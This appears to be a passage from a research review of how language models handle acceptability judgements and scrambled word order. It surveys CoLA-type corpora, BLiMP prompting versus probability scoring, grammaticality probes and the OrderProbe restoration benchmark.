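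Beauchemin and Khoury fine-tuned a BERT model for each of eight languages with the same settings. Four of their results are:

| Language | Corpus | Source of the test sentences | MCC × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | QFrCoLA | Same language guide as the training data | 57.8 ± 1.5 |
| English | CoLA | Publications absent from the training data | 54.4 ± 2.5 |
| Russian | RuCoLA | Translation and paraphrasing programs | 37.9 ± 3.0 |
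| Japanese | JCoLA | A linguistics journal with more complex examples | 6.7 ± 11.1 |

The ranking does not show that freer word order makes acceptability harder to judge. The French classifier had the easiest test, and its score fell to 28.6 on the sentences from the Académie française. The Japanese classifier was about as accurate as a classifier that accepts every sentence, but a multilingual model scored 32.8 on the same sentences, so the language itself did not cause the poor result.

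The choice of model also matters in Russian. In *RuCoLA*'s experiments, a large Russian RoBERTa scored 53 on the linguists' sentences, close to the human score of 57. It also scored 53 on machine-made sentences, where people scored 67. XLM-R scored only 17 on the two sets combined, so its failures on scrambled Russian may reflect weak performance on Russian in general as well as the effect of scrambling.

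None of these corpora reports results for word order separately. *QFrCoLA* and *RuCoLA* both put order errors in a broad syntax category, which makes up 53% of the unacceptable sentences from Russian publications but only about 15% of those in the French corpus. Order errors must be rarer still in the French corpus, unless some are among the constructions borrowed from English, which have their own category. The French BERT did best on syntax, with a score of 65.4, but that figure could hide poor results on word order.

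Minimal pairs offer a more controlled test. *TatBLiMP* (2026) describes a Turkish set, TurBLiMP, with 1,000 pairs for each of 16 grammatical phenomena, checked by native speakers. A similar set for Russian could put the same case error into all six orders of "Koshka poymala myshku" and pair each faulty sentence with its correct version. A model that has learned Russian case marking should score the correct version higher in every order. A classifier trained on *RuCoLA* should also accept all six correct sentences.

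## Large generative models and scrambled sentences

Nearly all the acceptability classifiers described so far were fine-tuned encoders like BERT. Most people now use large causal models, which they prompt with written requests. These models differ from BERT in size, training and usually position encoding, so they may not share its successes or failures. Testing also differs, because a CoLA classifier can only accept or reject a sentence, while a user can ask a prompted model to do several things with the same scrambled words.

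### Judging, understanding and restoring

Take the scrambled words "letter the wrote she". A user could ask three questions about them:

| Ability | Question | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judging | Is this an acceptable English sentence? | No |
| Understanding | What does it mean? | A woman or girl wrote a letter |
| Restoring | What was the original order? | She wrote the letter |

A model can recover the meaning of scrambled words without restoring their original order, for example by rebuilding them as "the letter she wrote". It can also reject the words without doing either.

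A model can also understand a scrambled sentence without misjudging its acceptability. A chatbot should try to answer a jumbled question, and doing so usefully doesn't imply that the question was well formed. It fails at judging only if the user asks whether the words are an acceptable sentence and it says yes. When BERT gave the same answer to a shuffled film review as to the original, it was doing something closer to understanding than to judging.

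Research on scrambled text has often concerned understanding. Studies from 2024 and 2025 looked at typoglycemia, in which the letters inside a word are rearranged. Kang, He and colleagues (2026) write in *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* that language models can often still understand such text. Typoglycemia is a different problem from shuffled words because the words themselves can stay in their usual order.

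### Prompted judgements

*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna on 348 BLiMP pairs, each already judged by about 20 crowd workers. In one version, the model chose the better sentence of each pair. In the other, it rated every sentence separately from 1 to 5, and the two sentences of a pair never appeared in the same request.

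The table shows how often each judge preferred the same sentence as the majority of the remaining crowd workers. The last column shows how many of the 19 doubtful BLiMP labels each judge questioned. A label is doubtful if no more than half of the workers chose the sentence it marks as acceptable. Human panels are random samples of the crowd workers, so their figures are averages over many samples.

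| Judge | Agreement with majority (%) | Doubtful labels questioned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 86.9 | 47 |
| Majority of five people | 93.4 | 44 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, choosing | 95.3 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, choosing | 94.0 | 20 |
| GPT-6 Luna, choosing | 93.7 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, rating | 90.1 | 39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, rating | 82.7 | 52 |
| GPT-6 Luna, rating | 81.2 | 38 |

When choosing between two sentences, all three models matched the majority slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But their answers rarely went against a label that people doubted. For example, BLiMP labels "James is pleasant to flee from" acceptable, rather than "James is apt to flee from". Only half of the workers chose the first sentence, but no model's answer went against the label in either version of the test. The models may apply the textbook rule more reliably than the workers.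 BLiMP may also have been in their training data, because it has been public since 2019. The exact percentages are not very reliable because there were only 19 doubtful pairs.

The result was weaker in Quebec French, where the models agreed with the majority on 90 to 92% of 1,693 pairs, compared with 93% for five people. None of the three models is its developer's strongest, so stronger models may do better.

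BLiMP pairs contain small errors, and neither dataset tests heavy scrambling. A data check in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. Wang, Qiu and colleagues made ungrammatical sentences by inserting one to five random tokens, deleting one to five, or shuffling five neighbouring tokens. They then had a large language model judge a sample of 5,000 sentence pairs, and it called 93.7% of the damaged sentences ungrammatical. The other 6% may not all be mistakes, because some edits leave a grammatical sentence. The figure also combines the three kinds of edit, so it doesn't show the rate for shuffling alone.

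Reasoning at length before answering doesn't always help. *Explain-then-Process* (2025) gives an example with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024:

- Only a popsicle that Danielle admires ever freezes. (acceptable)
- A popsicle that only Danielle admires ever freezes. (unacceptable)

The two sentences are identical except for the position of "only". In the second, "only" applies to Danielle and no longer licenses "ever". Models asked to compare such pairs typically began by paraphrasing both sentences, which often hid the grammatical detail that mattered, because a paraphrase of a faulty sentence is usually acceptable. The paper proposes having a model explain the relevant grammar rule first.

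### Prompts compared with probabilities

A researcher can also judge a sentence by the probability that a model assigns to it, as in the usual scoring of BLiMP. In studies from 2023 and 2024, small models did much worse when prompted than when scored by probability, and the gap shrank in larger models. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) repeated the comparison on 17 newer models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters.

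His 282 pairs differ in which word is stressed. If someone asks who Phil gave a book to, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a good answer and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is not. Comparing probabilities worked better than guessing in every model. Prompting worked poorly in the small models and generally better in larger ones, and asking a model to choose between two sentences usually worked better than asking it a yes-or-no question about one. In the three largest Gemma 4 models, choosing between sentences worked much better than comparing probabilities with at least one of the two prompts tested.

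Pasternak suggests that this is because models rarely write stressed words in capitals or bold unprompted, which makes their probabilities for such text less informative. To test this, he marked the stress with random symbols instead. Both methods got worse, but probabilities lost proportionally more. Prompting might have a similar advantage when both sentences of a pair are oddly ordered, but he didn't test this, since all his sentences are grammatical and have normal word order.

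Prompting a model to choose between two sentences can be compared fairly with checking which one it assigns the higher probability, because both methods use the same pair and guessing scores 50% in each. Prompting a model to rate each sentence separately puts prompting at some disadvantage, because ratings can tie. In Tang and Qu's test, for example, a model that gave both sentences a 4 failed the pair, whereas two probabilities are almost never equal.

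Agreement between the two methods is weaker confirmation than it seems, because they share some errors. Tang and Qu also scored ten open models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, by probability. On pairs where most people supported the label but Gemini's ratings did not, the open models' accuracy was 18.9 percentage points lower than on the other pairs where most people supported the label.

### Single sentences and fine-tuning

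CoLA requires judging each sentence on its own, which is hard to do from its probability. The ungrammatical sentence "The key to the cabinets are on the table" is short and uses common words, so a long grammatical sentence about an unusual event can easily have a lower probability. Comparing a grammatical sentence with a closely matched ungrammatical one largely avoids this problem. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) reports that the probabilities of the two sentences in such a pair are strongly correlated, and that the correlation weakens as their meanings differ more. Much of what affects one sentence's probability therefore also affects the other's, and cancels out in the comparison.

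Two studies let us compare prompting with fine-tuning on the same CoLA sentences, the 527 in-domain development examples. Beauchemin and Khoury report an average MCC of 0.639 for a fine-tuned BERT, and scores from −0.04 to 0.15 for untuned models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters, including Mistral and Llama 3.1. They conclude that these untuned models do not seem to have learned to make acceptability judgements in pre-training.

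That conclusion doesn't follow from the experiment. The team ran the models through a standard tool for "zero-shot classification", which was built for models trained on natural language inference. The tool turns each label into a statement and uses the model's inference layer to decide whether the text implies that statement. An ordinary generative model has no such trained layer, so we should expect scores near 0 regardless of its grammatical ability.

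*Using tournaments to calculate AUROC for zero-shot classification with LLMs* (2025) gives a better indication, reporting an F1 score of 0.895 for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, without fine-tuning. F1 combines the share of accepted sentences that are really acceptable with the share of acceptable sentences that the model accepts. It can't be compared directly with MCC, and it tends to be high on CoLA, where accepting every sentence gives about 0.82.

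But 69.3% of the sentences in this set are acceptable, which limits the possible MCC. If "acceptable" is the positive class, as is usual, an F1 of 0.895 corresponds to an MCC between about 0.61 and 0.75. GPT-4o-mini did about as well as the fine-tuned BERT, and possibly much better. Llama-3.2-3B had an F1 of only 0.671, lower than it would have scored by accepting every sentence. When the models compared sentences with one another instead of judging them one at a time, Llama's F1 rose to 0.831 and GPT-4o-mini's to 0.928.

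This comparison is still uneven in both directions. BERT had learned from 8,551 labelled examples, so it could pick up CoLA's conventions, such as counting clashes of meaning as violations, whereas a prompted model has to infer what "acceptable" covers. But a model from 2024 may have been trained on CoLA's public labels. Because fine-tuning measures what a model can learn to do with examples and prompting measures what it does with an instruction, a difference between their scores does not reflect grammatical knowledge alone.

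None of these CoLA results involves a current frontier model or shuffled sentences. The failures of fine-tuned BERT on altered word order therefore do not show how a frontier model would answer a direct question about the same sentence.

### A direction for grammaticality

Researchers can also look for a grammaticality signal inside a model, without prompting it for a judgement. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, looked for this signal in 25 causal models from the GPT-2, Llama, OLMo, Pythia and Qwen3 families, ranging from 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They represented each sentence by the last-layer vector at the sentence's final punctuation mark.

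Their probe is about as simple as a classifier can be. It averages the vectors of the grammatical sentences, averages those of the ungrammatical ones, and subtracts the second average from the first:

θ = μ₁ − μ₀

The probe classifies a new sentence with vector x as grammatical if θ · x is above zero. Suppose that, after centring the data, the grammatical average is (1, 0.5) and the ungrammatical average is (−1, −0.5). Then θ is (2, 1). For a new sentence at (0.5, −0.4), θ · x is 2 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the probe classifies it as grammatical.

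Li and Kim fitted the probe on examples from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, then tested it on all 67 sets of BLiMP sentences. They counted a set as a success if the probe beat versions fitted with shuffled labels by at least five percentage points. The probe succeeded on 9 sets with the smallest Pythia model, 63 with Qwen3-14B, and at least 27 with every other model.

For 40 of the sets, annotations mark the word where the bad sentence goes wrong, such as "likes" in "These dogs likes to jump". The team fitted separate probes on the token before this word, on the word itself and on the final punctuation mark. As expected, they found no signal before the error, since nothing is wrong yet. The signal appeared at the marked word and was still present at the punctuation mark. Probes on the punctuation mark succeeded on more sets, but the successful probes on the marked word were more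 accurate.

A probe fitted on one kind of error usually worked on others too. Model size explained about half of the variation in the probes' success at the point of the error and 59% at the end of the sentence. The largest model tested has 14 billion parameters, so the trend doesn't show what happens in today's much larger models.

Li and Kim tested whether the probe was only detecting improbable sentences by fitting it on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that relied on probability should become much less accurate, but this one's accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model.

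Even in five of the models with the strongest signals, successful probes averaged only about 67% accuracy on English, where guessing gives 50%. When probes only had to rank the two sentences in a pair, they were up to 13 points less accurate than a comparison of the sentences' probabilities in small models, and up to 7 points more accurate in large ones.

Wang and colleagues trained a more powerful probe on their sentences with inserted, deleted and shuffled tokens, using six models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. The probe outperformed the models' probabilities on CoLA, although CoLA's errors are mostly subtler than those in its training data. They scored both methods by the chance that a random acceptable sentence ranks above a random unacceptable one, which requires no threshold.

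The English probe also worked in other languages. With Gemma-2-9B, it scored 0.83 on the Swedish ScaLA corpus and 0.65 on the Russian RuCoLA corpus, while probabilities scored 0.66 and 0.47 (guessing gives 0.5). The Swedish corpus suits the probe especially well because its errors are also deletions and swaps.

The most useful result for word order comes from the reverse test, in which a probe trained on BLiMP's specific errors, such as faulty agreement, also detected the crude insertions, deletions and shuffles. The models apparently represent scrambled and subtly ungrammatical sentences in partly similar ways, so a classifier trained on subtle errors could learn to reject scrambled sentences too. Neither study shows that a model uses this signal when it answers a prompt.

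### Scrambled words and similarity between models

If a model internally restored the word order of a scrambled sentence, its representation of that sentence should resemble its representation of the intact one. Wu and Khosla provide a way to check this across 16 models. For each model, they measured the distance between every pair of sentence vectors in a set. They then correlated these distances between models, so a high correlation means that two models represent the same sentences as similar.

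With 750 generated sentences of 18 to 35 words, they gave one model of each pair the intact sentences and changed what the other received:

| Second model receives | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Intact sentences | 0.47 |
| Paraphrases | 0.44 |
| Scrambled words | 0.22 |
| Content words only, scrambled | 0.21 |

Scrambling the sentences more than halved the similarity even though it kept every word, while paraphrasing changed many of the words but had little effect on it. The models therefore did not fully restore the scrambled sentences. The scrambled versions also lost their punctuation, which may explain part of the drop.

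These figures come from the second-to-last layer. In the first layer, scrambled sentences matched almost as well as intact ones, and better than paraphrases. This makes sense because Wu and Khosla averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a sentence. Early in the network, those vectors still depend mostly on the individual words, so averaging them discards most information about word order. The effect of scrambling grew through the middle layers, as each word's vector came to depend more on its context.

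A model that represents a sentence as scrambled should give it a different representation from the original, and it needs that difference to judge acceptability well. A similarity of 0.22 therefore doesn't mean that the models failed to understand the scrambled sentences. Half of the 16 models are encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa, and none has more than about 7 billion parameters, so the averages don't show whether large causal models behave differently.

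### Restoring a fixed order

It is hard to score how well a model restores scrambled sentences, because many sets of words have several good orders. Kang and colleagues avoided this problem in OrderProbe, a benchmark of 3,543 fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Each has one conventional order, and native speakers removed any whose characters could form another established expression. The benchmark presents each expression in all 23 other orders, and an answer counts as correct only if all four characters are in the right places.

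The team tested 12 models between October 2025 and January 2026, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and several Qwen and Llama models. All are now at least a generation old. With a direct prompt, they restored 21% of the inputs on average, and the best, Qwen-3-14B, restored 31%. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average to 31%, and three worked examples raised it to 37%. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained most from step-by-step reasoning, rising from 20% to 62%.

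The models often explained an expression without restoring it, and sometimes read it too literally. One expression, made up of the characters for "topple", "state", "topple" and "city", describes a woman of extraordinary beauty. Given the scrambled characters, DeepSeek-V3 explained the meaning correctly, but Qwen-3-8B described the destruction of a country and its cities.

Restoration depended on how many characters still stood directly before their usual neighbour. If the correct order is ABCD, then BCDA keeps two neighbouring pairs, BC and CD. Of the 23 wrong orders, three keep two pairs, nine keep one and eleven keep none. The team also separated the cases in which a model could explain the intact expression well from those in which it could not:

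| Neighbouring pairs kept | Restored, intact expression explained well (%) | Restored, intact expression explained poorly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.4 | 4.8 |
| One | 28.8 | 7.6 |
| Two | 40.2 | 13.1 |

Keeping more neighbours helped in both groups, so the failures were not due only to a lack of knowledge about the expression. Knowledge still mattered a great deal, since models did better with no neighbours kept on expressions they could explain than with two kept on expressions they could not. The lowest figure, 4.8%, is close to the 4.2% expected from picking one of the 24 orders at random.

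The low averages may be partly due to the instructions. In the direct prompts they print, Kang and colleagues ask only for the meaning of the expression and don't mention that it is scrambled. They do ask for the likely order in the step-by-step prompt, so part of its advantage may come from stating the task. When they asked only for the restored expression, the success rate was 43.5% on a sample of 200 inputs. Human success rates ranged from 47% in Korean to 89% in Simplified Chinese, but the team had told participants to recover the order.

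OrderProbe also tests memory for particular expressions more than it tests grammar. The models restored about 30% of common expressions but only 10% of rare ones. English sentences are easier to restore because grammar rules out most possible orders, as the search with GPT-2 showed. A model that cannot restore a rare four-character expression may therefore still put "letter the wrote she" in order. Recognising that those words are not an acceptable sentence requires neither ability.
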